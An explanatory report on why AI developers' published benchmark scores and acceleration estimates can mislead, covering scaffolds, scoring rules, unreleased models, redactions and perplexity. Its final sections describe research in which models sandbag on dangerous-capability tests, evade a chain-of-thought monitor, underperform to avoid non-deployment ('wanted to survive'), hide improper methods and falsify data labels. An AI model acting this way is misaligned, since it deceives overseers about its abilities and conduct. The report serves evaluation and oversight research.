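A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it act in a series of steps. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI found changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by up to 11 percentage points. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), many models' scores jumped, with no change to the models themselves, when Epoch AI improved its own setup for that benchmark.

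The largest gap came from a mistake. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a run of SecEval, a multiple-choice security test, in which GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. The test allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that hosted the model rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The grading program then searched the error messages for the letters A to D as if they were answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. A reader who saw only the published figure of 0.3% would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about security.

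### One correct answer or several in a row

The same answers can produce very different scores under different scoring rules. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models and scored them in three ways:

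- the share of questions a model answered correctly on a single try
- the share of groups in which it succeeded at least once in four tries
- the share in which it succeeded consistently, across repeated tries and variants.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Under the third they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, has an 88.5% chance of being right four times in a row. The choice of rule matters far more for weaker models. One scored about 99% when a single success was enough and 19% when it had to succeed consistently.

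Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd, so these percentages do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Reporting single-try scores is standard practice, so the percentages are also not evidence that developers who do so are hiding anything.

The appropriate rule depends on the use. A company that wants to automate its invoices needs a model that gets them right every time. If someone uses a model to design a weapon, one success in many tries may be enough to cause harm. A developer that wanted to look both capable and safe would do the reverse, publishing the best of several tries on commercial benchmarks and requiring consistency on dangerous tasks.

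### How developers' scores compare with independent tests

If developers often inflated their scores, independent tests should give lower ones. Epoch AI checked this by running GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers and comparing its results with the published scores.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
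| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |

Mistral had published no score for the eighth model, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant. Six of the seven developers in the table reported a higher score than Epoch AI found, but the average difference was only about one point. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of two to three points, so the comparison could have missed a small exaggeration but not a large one. The result also covers only one well-known test that outsiders can easily repeat, and developers have least to gain from inflating their scores on such tests.

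Some gaps are larger. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings, but could not identify which ones because testers often do not report their prompts. The wording of a prompt may account for only part of such a gap. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and degrees of randomness, a range that could be due to chance.

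OpenAI's o3 is a clearer case. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that the model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. After the model's public release in April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* explains that the first figure probably came from a version that used more computing power than the released one. OpenAI's research chief had said at the announcement that the result used "aggressive" computing settings. That disclosure is evidence against an intent to deceive, but customers could easily have assumed the figure described the product they would get.

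Outsiders sometimes cannot test the same model as the developer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards passed some requests to an older model. On the coding benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic built the safeguards to prevent misuse, but they left the company as the main source of evidence about the stronger model.

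Independent summaries also depend partly on developers. The benchmarks Epoch AI lists for its capability index include its own tests, outside leaderboards and scores that developers reported.

### Results that arrive late or never

Readers cannot make any of these comparisons if the developer publishes nothing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said it had considered the first release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August.

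Google and OpenAI both gave reasons for their decisions, so the decisions were deliberate, but neither shows that the company had bad results to hide. Both reasons depend on labels the developer assigns. An "experimental" model can still have many users, and a model that is not the developer's most capable may still be the best available at some dangerous task.

Developers also stop reporting particular tests. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified after finding that most of the hard tasks its models failed had faulty grading, according to Capital & Compute's *AI Agent Benchmarks in 2026*. If correct solutions were failing, the old scores were too low and dropping the test was reasonable. Outsiders could also check OpenAI's reason by examining the tasks. When a benchmark simply disappears from the next system card, as more than half of Anthropic's index evaluations did between earlier launches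 and Opus 4.8, readers cannot tell whether the developer found it uninformative, too expensive or embarrassing.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest count of what developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check companies against its 100 criteria. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because of new criteria and the addition of less open companies. Of the 13 companies in that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index also covers much besides evaluations, including training data and the effects of a model's use, so a company's score can change a lot without the company publishing more or fewer test results.

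## Leaving unreleased models out of the measured trend

A developer can publish an accurate score for every model it releases and still appear to be improving more slowly than it is. Outsiders estimate the pace of progress by fitting a line through the scores of successive models, so the estimate depends on which models are included. They cannot include models they do not know about, and a developer's newest and strongest models are often unreleased.

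### Comparing models that took different tests

A capability index such as Anthropic's AECI can compare two models that have no test in common if a third model shares a test with each of them. Suppose model A solves 50% of an easy benchmark, and model B solves 88% of it and 50% of a harder one. Model C has taken only the harder benchmark and solves 88% of it. Under the item response formula, with the slope set to 1, going from 50% to 88% takes two units of capability. So B is two units above A and C is two units above B, which puts C four units above A. An index applies this reasoning to all its models and benchmarks at once.

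The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, describes how Anthropic calculates the AECI. The calculation uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few benchmarks and models link the public and internal data, so AECI values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

The index is least precise for the strongest models. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its estimated capability is about

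1 / (a√(np(1 − p)))

where a is the benchmark's slope. With 200 tasks and a slope of 1, the error is 0.14 units for a model that solves half of them and 0.51 units for one that solves 98%. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview, and its error bars were correspondingly wide.

To draw those bars, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. The bars show how much the score depends on particular benchmarks, but not how it would change with tests Anthropic never ran. The company called the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It used the ones it regularly tracks, and acknowledged that this is also a form of selection.

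### From the index to an acceleration factor

Anthropic looks for a change of pace by fitting one straight line to its models up to a chosen date, the breakpoint, and another to its models after that date. The acceleration factor is the second line's slope divided by the first's.

Anthropic includes only models that set a new high, and for each it uses the settings that gave the highest AECI score. This leaves few points, so a single model can change the result a lot. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three preceding models, and the factor ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

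Late releases can distort the factor even if every model eventually becomes public. Suppose a developer's rate of progress doubles from 10 to 20 index points a year at the start of January. If the public always sees new models three months late, outsiders will notice the change three months late but still measure a factor of 2. But if the delay grows from nothing to three months over the year, the 20 points gained by the end of December will appear to have taken 15 months, so outsiders will measure 16 points a year and a factor of only 1.6.

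Permanently withholding the strongest models can flatten the trend line further. When only new highs count, leaving out the leading model means that a weaker model it would have ruled out now counts too. The line that excludes the withheld model then ends at that weaker model.

### Claude Opus 4.7 with and without Mythos Preview

One case shows the size of this effect because Anthropic published scores for both the released and the unreleased model. It released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public on April 16, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the new model did not match Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of safety concerns.

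In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that February. The line rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 is about 1.0 point above the line, which puts it about four weeks ahead of the trend, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above, or about five months ahead.

A simplified calculation shows what this does to the acceleration factor. If the second line starts on the old one at the breakpoint and ends at the newest model, the factor is

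1 + r / (13.6y)

where r is the model's height above the old line in points and y is the number of years since the breakpoint. The table treats both models as if they came out on April 16. Mythos Preview was slightly earlier, so its true figures would be a little higher.

| Time since the breakpoint | Factor if the line ends at Opus 4.7 | Factor if it ends at Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 1.38 | 3.22 |
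| 6 months | 1.15 | 1.85 |
| 12 months | 1.07 | 1.43 |

An outsider who did not know about Mythos Preview would have thought Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's best model and concluded that the company's pace had hardly changed. Even the 1.38 in the first row is not evidence of acceleration, because one point is within the error bars of the old trend. The public index would not have corrected this impression, since Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* scores the model at 157 and Opus 4.6 at 156.

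Including Mythos Preview could also make a one-time jump look like a lasting acceleration. If the jump came simply from Anthropic building a larger model than usual, it might not recur, and later models might improve at the old pace from a higher level. A two-piece line cannot distinguish these cases until there are more models after the jump, and those models may also be unreleased if the company uses its newest models internally first.

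### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward by the time of Mythos Preview, but concluded that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that AI had not significantly helped them. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

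It also argued that any help AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from earlier, weaker models. The new model's own contribution would appear only in its successors' scores, so an index can miss an acceleration that has already begun.

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold from using Mythos Preview. The company estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold, because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. If progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, that estimate implies a power of ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Outsiders cannot check the company's estimate, and if the power were 0.5, a fourfold gain would be enough to double the rate.

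Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or different in kind. Anthropic noted that it had concentrated on positive claims. The follow-up therefore would not have covered any contributions that staff had overlooked.

### The February and August risk reports

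In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the models it had at the time and argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May. By then Mythos Preview existed and outscored Opus 4.6, but neither METR's original review nor its updated version covered the newer model.

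METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought Anthropic's survey of staff who used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR objected that the argument did not account for AI greatly accelerating AI research before it could automate all of it.

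Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Without this evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Outsiders would have had much less evidence if Opus 4.6 had not been released, since no customers would have been using it.

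According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. The report disclosed Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company saw signs that its models' ability to carry out research and development was accelerating.

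The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version acknowledged that the factor might be higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The estimated speed-up was 1.97, and the difference between that and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such calculation. A reader who knew only that the speed-up was significant but less than twofold might have guessed 1.5. Publishing the estimate with a range would have shown how close the decision was. METR's review, which made this clear, appeared on November 5, nearly four months after the period the report covered.

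### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its own assessment of Anthropic's pace on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the benchmark data covered unreleased models as well as released ones. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's scores.

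Brinsa explains that METR could date models Anthropic had never released by the day most employees got access. This puts public and internal models on one timeline and avoids the distortion that growing release delays would cause.

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's progress on the AECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

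Whether progress appears to speed up or slow down can depend on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Suppose four models, released at equal intervals, score 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% on a benchmark. Under the item response formula, capability rose by 1.39 units, then 1.56, then 1.65, so progress sped up. If task difficulty instead follows a normal distribution, the gains are 0.84, 0.80 and 0.68 standard deviations, so progress slowed down. The two assumptions give the most different results near the top of the scale, and METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

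Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was and favor a figure closer to 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so including their scores may make the estimate of Anthropic's own progress less accurate. That explanation is compatible with 1.9.

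Unreleased models had a smaller but clear effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares METR's figure with the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card for one of its Haiku models. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. The speed-up over the old pace therefore rose from 70% to 90%, so the earlier chart missed more than a fifth of it.

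The unreleased models also made a single jump a less likely explanation for the trend. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, on the public models alone, someone could argue for one jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. Brinsa likewise reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

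The choice of baseline period matters as much as the choice of models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, a month before the date from which Epoch AI found that progress across all developers had sped up by 90%. METR therefore compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period that was already fast for the field as a whole, although Anthropic itself may have been relatively slow for part of it. Anthropic's safety policy uses the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, so a factor of 1.9 on METR's baseline could correspond to a much higher one on the policy's.

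### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. Applied to the main estimate of 1.9, that share would mean AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR described the 80% as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

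Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls in October, their average answer was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. If the relationship implied by Anthropic's April estimate still held, a 12-fold gain would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is close to the 1.7 above. The polls are weak support for that figure because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR considered the results very loose evidence.

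METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The benchmark trend was only one reason for this conclusion, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was also uncertain how far progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to broader work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

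Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR changed its mind, which suggests that the internal evidence was strong, but readers largely have to trust that it was.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report, and used it to withhold most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the material that METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published case therefore relies heavily on the AECI.

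Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this reason without endorsing it.

The explanation is plausible. A method that doubles the pace of research would be valuable to competitors, and the most informative evidence that it exists would show how it works. This also means that readers cannot infer much about the redacted material from Anthropic's decision to withhold it. In the simplest models of disclosure, silence suggests bad news because publishing would not harm the developer. Here, publishing would harm Anthropic whether the evidence pointed to a faster or a slower pace. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both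 sides were unsure how to combine it.

Redaction is still less misleading than leaving a model off a chart without comment. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the public evidence is incomplete and roughly which subjects are missing. When a chart omits an internal model that nobody outside the developer has heard of, readers get no such warning.

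METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact.

### When the threshold was met

The evidence for acceleration grew stronger during the autumn, but Anthropic's judgment about its threshold also depended on what it counted as evidence. In September it reported no sustained doubling due to AI. But METR later found it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. After reading the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

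On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies to expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. The judgment also fits the company's point in April that an index measures what has already happened.

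Unreleased models matter because a forecast of the next model's capabilities depends heavily on the most recent data points, and usually only the developer has all of them. Outsiders who extrapolated from Opus 4.7 alone in April would have expected the old pace to continue, while Anthropic already knew about Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026 OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the measure uses the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens,

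perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 20%, the perplexity falls to 5.

A perplexity series leaves a developer fewer choices than a capability index does, because it needs no scaffold, answer grading or decision about how many attempts to allow. If the text and method are fixed, scores are comparable across models. Models can also keep improving on perplexity after they have saturated a multiple-choice test, which avoids much of the uncertainty at the top of the scale.

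The developer still has to choose the text. A model may predict computer code much better than its predecessor does but news articles only slightly better. It can also score extremely well on a text it memorized during training. Using a text written after training ended reduces this risk.

Perplexity also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each need 400 bits to encode the same passage, so they predict it equally well. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 2^(400/250), or about 3.0, and 2^(400/200), or 4.0. A developer that changed how it splits text from one model to the next could therefore make progress appear faster or slower than it was. Reporting bits per character of text avoids this.

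The acceleration factor also depends on the scale used to plot the series. If perplexity falls from 10 to 8 and then to 6.4 over two equal periods, the absolute reductions are 2 and 1.6, so the pace appears to slow to 0.8 times what it was. In percentage terms the pace is steady, because each reduction is 20%.

A larger limitation is that perplexity mainly reflects what a model learns by predicting text. Developers then train their models further to reason through problems, use tools and complete long tasks. This training can make a model much more useful for research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and may even worsen them. If recent acceleration came mostly from this later training, a perplexity series might not show it.

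Using perplexity does not prevent omissions either, since a developer can leave its newest model out of a perplexity chart as easily as out of an index. An omission would be easier to notice if the developer committed in advance to publishing each month the perplexity of the best model its employees can use, measured on text written after that model's training ended.

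## Models that underperform on purpose

A developer can publish every test score for its newest model and still report figures that are too low, because models sometimes do worse than they can. A model may refuse a dangerous question, and the grader may count the refusal as a wrong answer. It may underperform because someone instructed it to or trained it to. It may also infer that a high score would have unwelcome consequences and hold back without any instruction. Researchers have produced all four in experiments, but it is much less certain that the last occurs in developers' routine testing.

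### Refusals that count as wrong answers

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many tests of dangerous capabilities consist of such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives two scores for some of its biology tests. On 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

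The lower figure assumes that the model could not have answered any question it refused, and the higher one assumes that it could have answered them all. If the refused questions were as hard for the model as the rest, its score without refusals would be

55.8 / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 60%

where 0.073 is the share of questions it refused. All three figures are far above 31%, the expert-level score that OpenAI uses as a warning sign, so the choice between them does not matter here. It would matter for a model whose scores fell on either side of the line.

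Counting refusals as correct can also look like progress, because a model that refuses more questions gets a higher adjusted score without knowing more. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed most of the large increases in reported scores to safety training.

Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1, its strongest model in early September 2026, for automated biology tests that tend to provoke refusals. Without safeguards, the model should refuse much less often, and its score better indicates what an attacker could do with the model after bypassing the safeguards.

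### Models told or trained to underperform

Van der Weij and co-authors instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest models at the time, to answer dangerous questions wrongly. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The models' scores on these questions fell, while their scores on general tests stayed roughly the same. Testers might think a model was safe if it did well in history and law but badly in virology, whereas they would be suspicious of a model that failed at everything.

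The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models to hide knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. The models learned this from artificial questions but also underperformed on WMDP. A model trained to show a behavior so that researchers can study it is called a model organism. These models are useful for research because testers can use the password to get the true score and compare it with the false one. Van der Weij and co-authors found that models could also aim for a particular score. This matters for capability thresholds because a score just below the line attracts less attention than a very low one.

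These experiments showed that models can underperform selectively, but provided no evidence about how often they do so without instructions or special training. The results are more directly relevant to dishonest developers, who could give a model such instructions themselves.

OpenAI ran a similar test on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with 400 WMDP questions and three attempts at each. The instruction to sandbag lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%, a net loss of about 19% of the normally correct answers. Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so a reader who did not know the true score would see nothing odd about 68.9%.

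OpenAI then measured how often an automated monitor could spot the sandbagging from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When the prompt also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a benchmark of 50 coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol did not underperform on the coding tasks, even when the prompt told it to. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

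This finding shows what Astra can do when asked to hide its sandbagging. When the prompt mentioned the monitor but did not ask Astra to evade it, the monitor caught about as much sandbagging as before.

OpenAI also checked whether Astra could distort a test of how easy it is to monitor. When told to be less transparent, Astra revealed less in its reasoning about its cheating on coding tasks, but telling it to be more transparent did not make it reveal more. Astra therefore could not make itself look easier to monitor than it was, which is the error that would give a developer false confidence.

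### Models that respond to stated consequences

Some experiments come closer to spontaneous sandbagging because nobody tells the model to fail. In 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, gave several models multiplication problems and documents indicating that a score above 50% would prevent the model's deployment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34% in this test and 99% in a comparison version where a high score had good consequences. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 showed smaller drops.

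The two Claude models underperformed even when the researchers removed the research goal from the prompt, so the behavior did not depend entirely on being given that goal. The models still received a warning, which an ordinary test question does not include.

OpenAI and Apollo Research published joint work on the problem in 2025. In one example, OpenAI's o3 was about to take a chemistry test when it found a document indicating that a high score would prevent its deployment. It wrote in its chain of thought that it wanted to survive and therefore had to get some questions wrong on purpose.

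The researchers then trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to consult a set of rules against deception before acting. They tested the models in 26 evaluations of covert actions, including sandbagging. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models often recognized that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the chain of thought to strengthen this recognition, and more common when they removed it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing the tests, in which case that part would not carry over to real use.

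Anthropic found a different kind of deliberate underperformance in Claude Mythos Preview, which submitted a less accurate answer than it could have given so as not to look suspicious. A more accurate answer might have revealed how the model had obtained it. Unlike a sandbagging model, which hides its ability, the model was hiding its conduct. If a model gets an exact answer by improper means and submits a rougher one, the rougher answer may be closer to what it could have achieved honestly. An evaluator who treated this as ordinary sandbagging and corrected the score upward could make the score less accurate. The episode is still relevant to sandbagging because it shows a model adjusting the quality of its work according to how an observer would interpret it.

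### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic checked Mythos 5.1 for spontaneous sandbagging in 500 transcripts of the helpful-only version taking biology and chemistry tests and 300 transcripts of the regular version taking cybersecurity tests. A grader model rated each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the model had considered sandbagging or done it. No transcript scored above 1 for sandbagging. One received a higher rating for strange behavior, but the model's output had broken down into gibberish, which did not appear deliberate.

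How reassuring this is depends on how often the grader would recognize sandbagging. Suppose the model sandbagged in 5% of its runs. A perfect grader would almost certainly have found some cases among 500 transcripts. If the grader caught only one case in ten, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 0.05 × 0.1)^500 ≈ 8%

If it caught one in a hundred, the chance would be 78%. OpenAI's results for Astra show that detection rates can be this low, although they came from a different model that had been told to hide. In what it described as a lightweight audit, Anthropic looked for visible signs of sandbagging but did not compare the model's scores with and without a reason to underperform.

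Testing the helpful-only version also limits what Anthropic can conclude. That version is better for measuring knowledge because it avoids refusals. But if safety training made the regular model tend to withhold dangerous knowledge, a version without that training might not do the same.

Apollo measured something close to spontaneous underperformance in Astra by giving it a simulated research task on AI welfare (whether AI systems can be harmed) and checking whether it labeled the data honestly. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data could harm the AI systems concerned, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, which suggests that the earlier falsification was not simple carelessness. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging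 AI safety research.

A rate of 0.17% would hardly affect a capability score. To lower its score by five percentage points, a model has to fail deliberately on at least 5% of the tasks. Unlike a cyberattack or the theft of a model, which can do damage in a single incident, sandbagging usually has to be repeated to matter. But if a test's outcome depends on a few very hard tasks, a handful of deliberate failures could keep a model under a threshold.

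Some people inside OpenAI are more concerned than these figures suggest. Transformer, a news site, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company, as very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. Williams's warning is worth taking seriously because of his job, but it includes no rate or comparison that others could check.

The April 2026 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. A model would need some of both to sandbag successfully. In earlier tests of seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, models passed two of five stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges. Such tests can show that a model would be bad at sandbagging,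 but once models pass them, developers need other evidence that the models do not sandbag.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relied on a similar argument, claiming that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its stated limitations included the possibilities that these capabilities were stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believed.

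### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Recent models show higher rates of it, but developers count it in different ways. The figures below for Astra come from OpenAI's system card. Those for Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Anthropic's November 2026 model, come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

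| Model and setting | What counts as awareness | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's deception tests | The chain of thought mentions being tested | 41.1% | 27.7% for GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra on replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | The chain of thought shows awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's behavioral audit | Internal signals link awareness to a choice the model makes | 43% | 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 |

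These rates do not show how much awareness changes a score. Suppose a model scores 80% when it does not suspect a test and 50% when it does, and it suspects one in 40% of runs. The published average will be 68%, and readers cannot work out the two separate scores from it. Comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with the rest would not isolate the effect of awareness, because unusually hard or artificial tasks may cause both suspicion and failure. A better experiment gives the model the same tasks with and without a cue that it is being tested.

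The blogger peralice reported such an experiment on cheating in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026). The task contained a tempting shortcut, and one of the two prompts included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task, and peralice called the results very tentative.

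A model's cheating rate can affect its capability score. If a model normally uses shortcuts to pass tests but stops when it recognizes that it is being tested, its score will fall. The lower score would be a better measure of its skill but a worse guide to its behavior in ordinary work.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that using surrounding text to make models more aware of being evaluated increased underperformance. The researchers searched for text that would raise this awareness, so the result shows how far a prompt can push a model. Ordinary tests may have a much smaller effect. The paper recommends testing models under a range of prompts, because a score from one fixed setup can depend on how that setup appears to the model.

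Awareness of being tested can also make models behave worse. Anthropic examined an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In some transcripts, the translated text indicated that the model had recognized that it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request, yet it complied. In others it behaved well, but appeared to regard the conversation as a graded exercise even though nobody had mentioned grading. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, so they do not show how common either pattern is.

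Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic reported a high rate of awareness without estimating how much it changed the model's behavior or in which direction. Readers therefore cannot tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

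Developers sometimes respond by publishing less. Willison (2025) quoted a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card in which Anthropic said it was not reporting full results from a set of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail. The model had often recognized the scenarios as tests, so the company no longer trusted the results to represent real behavior. That is a sound reason to distrust the results, but publishing them with a warning would have let readers judge for themselves.

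### Underperformance during training

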